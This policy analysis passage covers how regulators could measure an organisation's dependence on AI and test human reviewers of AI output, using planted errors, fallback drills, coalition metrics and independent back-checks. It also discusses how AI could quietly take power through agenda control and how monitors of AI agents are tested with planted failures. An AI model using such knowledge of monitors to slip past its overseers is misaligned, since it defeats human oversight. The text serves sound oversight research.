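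The total is as easy to distort as the label. Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions a quarter and reports AI involvement in 4,000, or 40%. It leaves out 3,000 others that pass through a fraud filter, which arrived in an update to its accounting software. Including them would raise the share to 70%. As with New York City's lists of AI tools, the omission may be innocent, and purchasing records could reveal it. The office also doesn't know that some caseworkers draft refusal letters with a chatbot on their own phones. This use is harder to count because staff who admit to it may be admitting to breaking the rules, so an anonymous survey would probably produce a better figure than the office's own report.

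Some of the most detailed public figures on delegation come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies large samples of conversations with Claude. Anthropic (2026) sorts them into five types, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation. The automation types are directive conversations, such as a request to translate a document, and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then a more casual version. The augmentation types are working on a task together, checking the user's own work, and learning. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's consumer site in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025.

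These categories describe how a conversation went, not whether the person could have managed alone. A professional translator who hands over a routine document counts as automation, while a beginner who works through every step with Claude counts as augmentation, even though the beginner is the one who would be stuck without it. Augmentation also doesn't amount to human oversight, since somebody can exchange ten messages with an AI system without noticing that it is wrong. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* nevertheless presents the November figure as human oversight.

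Which product is counted can matter more than the small changes between editions. In the latest edition (June 2026), Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool that carries out long tasks largely by itself, than in chat and Cowork, another Claude product. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same tasks. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code. A company that reported only its chat use would therefore appear to delegate less to AI than it did.

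The automation share could fall while people delegate more work to AI. In February 2026 it fell sharply in traffic from software that developers connect directly to Claude, where people are generally less involved. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, by then a large part of this traffic, splits a programming job into smaller requests, which the index labels as separate tasks. Counting these requests separately can change the index's percentages even if people delegate as much work as before.

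Dependence could also be measured in hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents directed by the company's employees worked six hours for every hour of human work. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, points out that this ratio excludes agents running entirely on their own. Agent hours are also a poor guide to dependence, because a person might do an hour of an agent's work in minutes or be unable to do it at all.

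Wilmers and colleagues provide a more useful figure for a regulator, the share of the working week that employees would need to read everything their agents produced. Even for non-technical employees, this share was half. If reading everything took longer than the working week, employees could not review it all, whatever the policy on human review. But an office could lower the share by having its agents write shorter summaries, so a regulator would have to specify what reviewers need to read.

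### Signs of dependence in conversations

People sometimes reveal their dependence on AI in what they type. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It also rated four conditions that might make such harm more likely.

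One of those conditions, "reliance and dependency", comes closest to a dependence scale for individuals. In a mild case, the person checks with the AI out of habit but functions normally without it. In a moderate case, the person is distressed when the AI is unavailable, and in a severe case, they can't get through the day without it.

Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the three severe ratings, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. It was more common where users showed more reliance, which is some reason to monitor reliance as a warning sign. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because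 people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

Small rating errors could greatly affect rates this low. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors would account for most of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues also found more distortion potential in late 2025 than in late 2024, but they compared conversations on which users had chosen to send feedback, and the kind of people who did so may have changed.

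Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to analyzing one conversation at a time, which is a larger problem for measuring dependence. A user who consulted Claude about thirty small decisions a day could appear as thirty unremarkable conversations. The method would be even less likely to detect dependence in the workplace, where a caseworker who can't classify a client without AI has no reason to tell the AI that and will probably just ask for a summary of the file.

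Satisfaction scores would be no substitute, because users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential than to conversations in general. If regulators asked providers to report reliance rates, a provider could easily lower its rate by making the screening step stricter, even if its users' behavior did not change. The screen in this study kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the scales.

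### Who can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND propose measuring who has the power to decide rather than how much AI is used. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever anyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are.

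In a hypothetical office, three caseworkers decide each application by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a case, so there are three minimal coalitions, each with two human members. The office then replaces the panel with an AI system and one caseworker. A decision now takes effect only if the system recommends it and the caseworker signs, which the caseworker always does.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Human share |
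|---|---|---|---|
| Three caseworkers vote | Three pairs of caseworkers | 2 | 100% |
| AI recommends and a caseworker must sign, according to the rules | The AI and the caseworker | 2 | 50% |
| The same office, if the caseworker would sign anything | The AI alone | 1 | 0% |

An office that filled in the metrics from its rulebook would report the middle row, and the regulator would count a human who changes nothing in practice. The office would look even less dependent on AI if its rulebook let the caseworker override the system, as Article 14 generally requires, because on paper the caseworker alone would be decisive and the AI would belong to no minimal coalition.

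A careful caseworker working with a flawless system would sign off every time, so an unbroken run of signatures doesn't prove that they are a formality. Whether the caseworker really belongs in the coalition depends on the hit rate, which the office's records alone can't show.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure. If the minimum were one human in every decisive coalition, organisations could comply symbolically by adding signatures. But Moon and Boudreaux also want the thresholds to reflect whether people could reverse the arrangement, and they recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. This part of the proposal is more demanding because adding signatures would not make an organisation more able to do so.

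AI can also take power by controlling the options that people see, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. Suppose the system picks five training courses out of 60 for each client, and the caseworker and client choose freely among the five. If the office applied the metrics only to that last choice, it would report that humans alone made the choice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism practically invisible, because people don't know about the options that AI has excluded. A regulator could make it visible by asking an experienced adviser to draw up shortlists from all 60 courses for a random sample of clients, and comparing them with the system's shortlists.

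In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An office where one human manager settled everything would also fit that description, so a regulator would need to check who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux puts most weight on trends over time, such as how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. Trends are worth watching because each act of delegation may be reasonable by itself, but they mean little if an office changes its definitions partway through.

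### Switching the system off

An office can test its dependence on AI directly with a fallback drill, in which it switches the AI off and times how long staff take to resume work. A useful report on the drill would give this delay, the number of cases staff completed, and the share that someone outside the office judged correct.

The length of the drill matters. If an office normally completes 60 cases a day and staff manage 45 by hand, a one-day drill leaves 15 unfinished cases, which they can clear by the end of the week. After 20 working days without the system, the backlog would be 300 cases, or a full week's normal work, and the staff would probably be tired. An office that reported "75% of capacity" after a one-day drill would be accurately describing only the first day of an outage.

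Managers can also prepare for the test by choosing a quiet day, warning everyone, putting the most experienced assessors on duty and postponing difficult files, much as the Virginia schools changed their menus for testing periods. The regulator could choose the date and require the ordinary staff rota. An inspector should also check what the office has switched off, because staff may seem to cope without AI while the fraud filter and the chatbots on their phones are still running.

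Dependence also includes how hard it is to change the way AI performs a function, which a drill of this kind doesn't test. An office could test this by requesting a small change, such as giving less weight to gaps in a client's employment history, and timing how long it takes to come into effect. If only the supplier can make the change and it takes nine months, the office has little control over its own policy, however well its staff cope with an outage.

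During drills, clients may wait longer or get worse decisions. One alternative is to have staff handle a small random share of cases, perhaps 2%, without AI throughout the year. This would produce a continuous record of unaided performance and keep some people in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly argues that people need regular work without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. It is an opinion article, and its claim that better AI weakens oversight is plausible but depends on whether people lose the skills they stop using.

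### Whether skills survive

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring that loss with periodic "AI-off" assessments. If Q₁ and Q₂ are a person's unaided performance at times t₁ and t₂, the human cognitive drift rate is

(Q₂ − Q₁)/(t₂ − t₁).

Staff who fall from 80% correct to 74% over two years have a drift rate of −3 percentage points a year.

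Di Santi and Florida also define a dependency ratio, which divides the AI's performance alone by the performance of the person and the AI together. This ratio is a poor measure of dependence because it leaves out how well people do alone. If the AI gets 90% of cases right and the combined team gets 92%, the ratio is 0.98 whether the staff would get 85% or 40% right without help. If the system failed, only the office with staff at 40% would be in trouble. Di Santi and Florida have tried their metrics in a computer simulation but not in a workplace.

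Direct evidence that people lose skills is scarce. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* found it in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in a Lancet journal in 2025. They examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that helps to spot polyps, and they then randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

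The random assignment makes it unlikely that doctors saved the AI for patients with more to find. But the key comparison, between before and after, was not randomised, so the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so even if AI caused all of it, the loss could be slight or severe.

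The fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. It might also be regression to the mean, as with the office that caught eight of ten errors by luck. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring. The Polish study gives organisations good reason to test unaided skill, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much of that skill they will lose.

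A single office would struggle to detect a change of this size. With 100 unaided cases before and 100 after, and a detection rate of around 25%, the margin of error on the change would be about 12 percentage points, so a six-point fall could easily be mistaken for random variation. Regulators would have to pool results from many offices or test for several years.

Asking staff is cheaper but less reliable. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data for about 9,700 people, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely as the rest to say so. Anthropic notes that these answers do not rule out that skills are eroding.

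Some lost skills don't matter much. Sharma and colleagues see no loss of empowerment when people who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Similarly, an employment office could let its staff forget how to calculate a benefit by hand if a simple calculator would do the job. Losing the ability to recognise an unreasonable refusal would be far more serious, so AI-off tests should concentrate on the judgments staff need to oversee or replace the system.

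Tests of existing staff also miss the people an organisation never trained. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of agents grew. Such a company could report a drift rate of zero for years while fewer people entered the jobs in which its experts had learned their trade. In a theoretical model described by MIT, very accurate AI agents discourage individuals from learning. Because individual learning builds common knowledge, everybody in the model can end up worse off, and no single office would find this society-wide loss in its own test results.

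### Exit plans

Financial firms in the EU already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and similar firms need exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. They must document their plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. The law would cover a bank that rents an AI system for such a function, though it is not specifically about AI.

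An exit plan covers only one part of AI dependence, whether a firm can leave its supplier. A bank could satisfy its supervisor with a sound plan to move from one AI company to another, even though nobody at the bank can still assess a loan without AI. The two companies might also build their products on the same underlying model, so that one fault would disable both. If forty banks named the same alternative supplier, each plan might work on its own even though the supplier could not take on all forty at once, a problem that a supervisor can discover only by comparing the plans.

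DORA's exit rules concern outside suppliers, so a bank that built its own AI system could depend on it heavily without needing an exit plan. To measure AI dependence, a regulator would also have to ask all firms how they would perform the same function without AI, who would do the work, and when those people last did it. Some functions may have no realistic manual alternative. Screening millions of card payments for fraud is probably one, and a firm reporting honestly would say so and explain what it would shut down or limit instead.

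### When organisations exaggerate their AI use

All the distortions so far make an organisation look less dependent on AI than it is, but gaming can also make it look more dependent. If managers judge caseworkers by how often they use AI, a caseworker can write a letter as usual and then ask a chatbot to rephrase it, so that the letter counts as AI-assisted. Usage would rise while the office's ability to manage without AI stayed the same. A regulator relying on usage figures might then demand fallback plans for work that people were still doing themselves.

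Companies may exaggerate their use of AI to attract investors. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. According to the indictment, he told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. An estimate of the company's dependence on AI based on its own publicity would have greatly overstated it.

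A company can have reasons to tell investors that AI runs its operations and to tell a regulator that people make all the decisions. Comparing the two accounts takes little work, and a company that has given both will find it hard to attribute the discrepancy to different definitions unless it can produce the underlying case counts.

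## Testing overseers with planted errors

A tester can measure a reviewer's hit rate by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, and their records show how well the method can work and how it may become less effective over time.

### False weapons in real bags

Passengers hardly ever carry bombs, so an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other forbidden item to the image of a passenger's bag. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that about 1% to 4% of bags get a false item. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added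 one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the false item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Screeners who miss a false item also get a message (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The software records every hit and miss.

TIP also gives screeners practice. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, so adding false weapons should help screeners notice real ones. A screener's score therefore measures performance while false weapons are being added, and the screener might do worse if the airport stopped adding them.

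American clinical laboratories face a similar test, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Alongside patients' samples, the laboratories must process test samples whose correct results the testers withhold.

### What 1.2 million tests showed

The best evidence on TIP comes from a European airport. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 false items that 728 screeners saw over four years. It examined how many items it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one, and whether the scores predict success at detecting real weapons.

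They answered the first question by measuring reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. They split each screener's results randomly into two halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. Reliability rises with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long should have

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

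In the first six months, 93 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By this formula, a test four times as long should reach 2.8/3.1, or about 0.9. The researchers estimated that reaching 0.9 would take 357 items. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

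Roughly 100 items were enough for a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. But scores rose over the four years, and when most people score near the top, a test can no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 items and 0.8 required 324, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than 324.

Screeners may really have improved through experience or training, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, but these showed only about 500 objects, each from four angles. The average screener saw 345 false items in six months and would soon have seen the same objects again. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate recognition from improvement, and recommend replacing more of the easy images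 when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

To check whether TIP scores predicted how well screeners found real threats, the researchers used about 1,180 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real forbidden items through. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. Compared with the average detection rate of 79%, that would mean about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found this link in one dataset but not in another, so the much larger sample is useful, though it comes from a single airport.

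Screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the false ones shown by threat image projection (TIP). One reason may be that some TIP images are too easy to spot. Screeners at one airport thought that about a third of them looked unrealistic. TIP scores are therefore better for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real weapons they would catch. A regulator should be equally cautious about using a hit rate on planted AI errors to estimate how many real errors overseers would catch.

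### Planting errors in AI recommendations

The employment office could adapt this method to its caseworkers. It would first need a library of mistakes, preferably starting with ones the system has made, which appeals and rechecked files can reveal, because convincing mistakes are hard to invent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and the first versions were so basic that the AI models caught them easily. Better errors often required deleting something, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. For caseworkers, a recommendation that ignores a client's back injury would be a better test than one that gives the client's age as 140.

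The library should include plenty of mistakes that cause no visible problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident while missing such defects. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used eight planted defects, three of which people could find only by checking a claim against the evidence for it. An office needs such errors to tell whether caseworkers open the file or only read the recommendation.

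The software would then insert the errors at random, perhaps in 2% of cases, so that nobody could prepare for them. Somebody must first verify the right answer in each of these cases, or the "mistake" might be correct. Old files with the names changed would be safest, since no client is waiting for the decision. If the office uses current files, the software must hold each planted recommendation after the caseworker approves it, reveal the mistake and restore the correct version.

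*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar safeguard for doctors who edit AI-drafted emails to patients. The email system would block sending during a test, and doctors could suspend the tests when a message was urgent. Hunter and colleagues would never run such tests in live nuclear command and control, where even a brief deception is too dangerous. They would use a separate training environment instead, although this would make the tests less realistic.

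When scoring the test, the office should count what caseworkers do about a mistake, because a caseworker who doubts a recommendation but approves it anyway has not protected the client. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had made wrong. The experts agreed less with the wrong ratings than with the correct ones, yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

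The office also has to measure false alarms, or a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. TIP records were little help with this at the airport, because screeners also stop bags for harmless items such as large bottles of liquid. An office could have an independent assessor verify a random sample of ordinary recommendations and count how many of the correct ones staff rejected. It should publish the detection and false-alarm rates, not only d′, the sensitivity measure that combines them. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) found that screeners' d′ fell when the researchers merely told them to reject bags more readily.

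Some offices will have a second AI system that flags doubtful recommendations before staff see them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes testing staff with and without such a checker. In its hypothetical example, staff catch 91% of errors with the checker and 50% without it. An office that tested staff only with the checker would learn how well its clients are protected when the checker works, but not how many errors staff would catch if it failed.

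Planted errors need replacing once they have been used, probably faster than at the airport, because colleagues can describe memorable cases to one another. The office could retire an error once a team has seen it. To check the library of planted errors, an auditor could occasionally apply as a fictitious client in circumstances where the system usually gets the answer wrong, and follow the application through to a decision. If teams that score well on planted errors handle these applications no better than other teams do, the planted errors are a poor imitation of real ones.

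### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors. With hit rate h and n errors, the usual 95% interval is

h ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n).

If an office catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 percentage points, so its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 246 planted errors. The margin is wider when comparing two offices. If a second office catches 70 of 100, the margin on the difference is about 12 points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance.

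Planting 100 errors at a rate of 2% requires 5,000 reviewed cases. The table applies this calculation to the employment office, which handles 4,000 recommendations a quarter. It assumes that 20 caseworkers share the recommendations equally and catch 80% of the planted errors.

| Who takes the test | Planted errors per quarter | Margin on the hit rate | Time to reach 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
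| One caseworker | 4 | Too few to estimate | More than six years |
| A team of five | 20 | ±18 points | 15 months |
| The whole office | 80 | ±9 points | Under four months |
| Forty such offices | 3,200 | ±1.4 points | About two working days |

A regulator would therefore have to pool results by office, or by team over more than a year. Judging individuals each quarter would be unfair and inaccurate. A caseworker who catches 80% of errors still has an 18% chance of missing at least two of four planted errors. In an office of 20 equally good caseworkers, three or four would probably look incompetent each quarter, mostly different ones each time.

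Pooling results can hide people who need help. An office would also score 80% if 15 caseworkers caught 95% of errors and the other five caught 35%. Managers could keep a running total for each person and use it to offer training, but wait for far more data before drawing any firmer conclusion. The margins above are also somewhat too small, since they treat every result as independent. If all forty offices use the same 80 errors, the 3,200 results show how well staff handle those 80 errors, and another 80 might be harder.

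Measuring false alarms also requires a large sample. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25 if staff catch half the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the correct cases. Using 400 correct cases with the same 100 errors reduces it to 0.16. Adding correct cases is probably easier than inventing more errors.

Small review teams accumulate planted errors slowly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic read about 50 records of its internal AI agents' work each week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. If 2% of the records they read were planted, they would see one a week and need almost two years to reach 100. By then the agents would probably be making different mistakes.

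Such a team could plant errors more often, but the test would then resemble ordinary work less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are alarming, but a system that was wrong 30% of the time would not stay in use for long, and radiologists might behave differently with one that seldom failed.

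### No live trial yet

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have planted errors in the live work of people who review AI, though some organisations may run such tests privately. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research report that Apollo has planted failures in real records of AI agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no comparable test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on overseeing AI as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that use public sources, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible practice in that field.

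Simulations show that planted errors can reveal problems staff are unaware of. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, so a survey of them would have given a hospital a much more favorable picture than the test did.

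Whether regular testing makes people better at catching errors is a separate question. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students, who would answer multiple-choice questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. The trial would test whether the feedback makes students less likely to follow bad advice and whether it makes them reject good advice. They have published the design but no results. Even if the feedback helps, the trial would not show that the effect lasts for months in a real job. An employer could find out more by introducing the tests in randomly chosen teams first and having outsiders recheck ordinary cases from every team.

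### Staff who look for the plants

Caseworkers who know about the tests may start looking for planted errors instead of real ones. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many errors they would normally catch. This matters less if planted errors look just like real ones, because finding them then requires reading the file properly, which is what the office wants. But if planted errors have a telltale sign, such as an odd phrase or a missing time stamp, staff can catch all of them and still miss real errors. An office could check for this by mixing planted errors with real ones from the past and asking a few caseworkers to guess which are which. If they do better than chance, the planted errors need more work.

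Feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when the software shows that it has added no false weapon. Buser and colleagues see this as one reason to continue covert tests, which remind screeners that a threat can be real.

Hunter and colleagues accept that the tests could make staff anxious and harm morale. They add that some people might avoid the tests by using AI tools their employer doesn't monitor, and others might stop trusting good advice. The airport's screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them, though not when a false weapon would appear, and an AI deployer could be equally open. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* recommends sharing the results with the whole team anonymously. A single caseworker's results mean so little that the office would lose hardly any information by agreeing never to discipline anyone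 over them. It would be wise to put that promise in writing and consult staff representatives before the first test.

Most of the work is in preparing the errors. The office in the table would need 320 a year if it never reused one. If each took an experienced assessor an hour to write and check, that would be eight weeks' work. If forty offices shared one library, each would need to contribute about a day's work, but a leak from any of them could spoil the test for all. For a small deployer with a few hundred cases a year, planted errors make little sense except as training.

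### When experts disagree about the answer

Many decisions have no single right answer, so a caseworker who approves a debatable recommendation hasn't necessarily missed anything. *EduPanel* handled such judgments by planting errors of different sizes. Experts detected 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Because the hit rate in such tests depends heavily on the size of the planted errors, it means little unless the tester also reports that size.

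An employment office could ask three experienced assessors to judge each planted recommendation independently, and use only those that all three reject. The test would then be fair to staff, but it would leave out borderline cases, where clients may also suffer. Similarly, Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A software update could introduce a new kind of mistake that nobody catches while the hit rate on planted errors stays at 80%.

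### A deployer that chooses its own errors

A deployer can also easily game the result by choosing which errors to plant. Suppose staff catch 95% of glaring errors and 40% of subtle ones. If half the planted errors are glaring, the office reports a hit rate of 68%. If nine in ten are glaring, it reports 90%, even though staff work no differently and every figure is accurate. The deployer could also warn staff before a test or reuse errors they have already seen.

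Requiring a separate hit rate for each type of error would make the first trick harder, as long as the deployer didn't decide which errors counted as subtle. Covert applications from outsiders would expose some of the other tricks. But planted errors can support comparisons between deployers only if someone independent of the deployers chooses the errors and keeps the answers secret.

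## Auditors, spot checks and the choice of indicators

A tester whom the deployer can choose and dismiss is hardly independent. Organisations usually hire and pay their own auditors, as employers do under New York City's law on hiring tools. The best evidence on what happens when organisations can't do this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Many factories hired private auditors, who had to measure pollution in three seasons and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*,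 found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers and the board ran a two-year experiment with the 473 plants that needed a private audit in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

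- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited such plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of one of these back-checks, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

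Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, and the back-checks found 59%. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster below the limit. Auditors also overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing an unremarkable figure cost less than taking a measurement. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

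The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, with auditors reporting particle readings just below the limit at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. The board mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for pollution at many times the limit, so a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from an honest report.

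In a parallel experiment, the board raised its own inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant a year. Citations more than doubled, but pollution did not fall significantly, according to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the experiment's funder. The estimated fall was about half as large as the one from better audits, so more inspections alone may have had a modest effect that the experiment could not confirm.

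The researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes to the audits. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, because reported pollution jumped when it began. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and skip the work, and even with them, an auditor who relies on the plant for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The changes did not make plants significantly more likely to file. Under both systems, between 26% and 36% of plants submitted no audit in a given year.

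In 2012, Gujarat's board approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecking, and it put them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), the funder. Software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them.

### Buying the auditor's goodwill

In China, having the central government assign and pay air-quality monitors did not keep them independent. In 2016 it took monitoring stations away from city governments, some of which had sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings, and assigned them to six private firms, which it paid directly. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then began giving their assigned firm other public contracts. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed one, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellites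 detected no change.

A firm that audits a deployer's human oversight could easily sell training or software to the same deployer. A regulator could forbid this during the audit and for some time afterwards. Fisman and colleagues speculate that China avoided such a ban because it might have discouraged firms from bidding. That risk would be real in AI, where few firms may have the necessary skills.

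The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted, with no such increase where leaders were too close to retirement. Fining an agency may therefore do little if the manager who falsified its report has already been promoted because of it.

### Back-checking human oversight

Oversight of AI deployers could copy random assignment of auditors, central payment and unannounced back-checks, funded by a levy on the deployers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. Longer assignments would probably suit AI systems, since an auditor has to understand both the software and the decisions it supports.

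A back-check of the employment office's report would repeat three measurements. The checker would recount the overrides from the original files and check whether each one changed what the client received, which would expose caseworkers who altered harmless details to reach a quota. The checker would also compare the recorded review times with the computer's log of which documents the caseworker opened. Finally, independent assessors would decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the caseworker's decision, to estimate how many errors staff caught and how many they missed.

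The office would have to preserve each file as it stood on the day the caseworker handled it, and the version of the AI system used, or the assessors might be judging a different case. Even then they could not tell how carefully the caseworker had read the file. Planted errors test that better.

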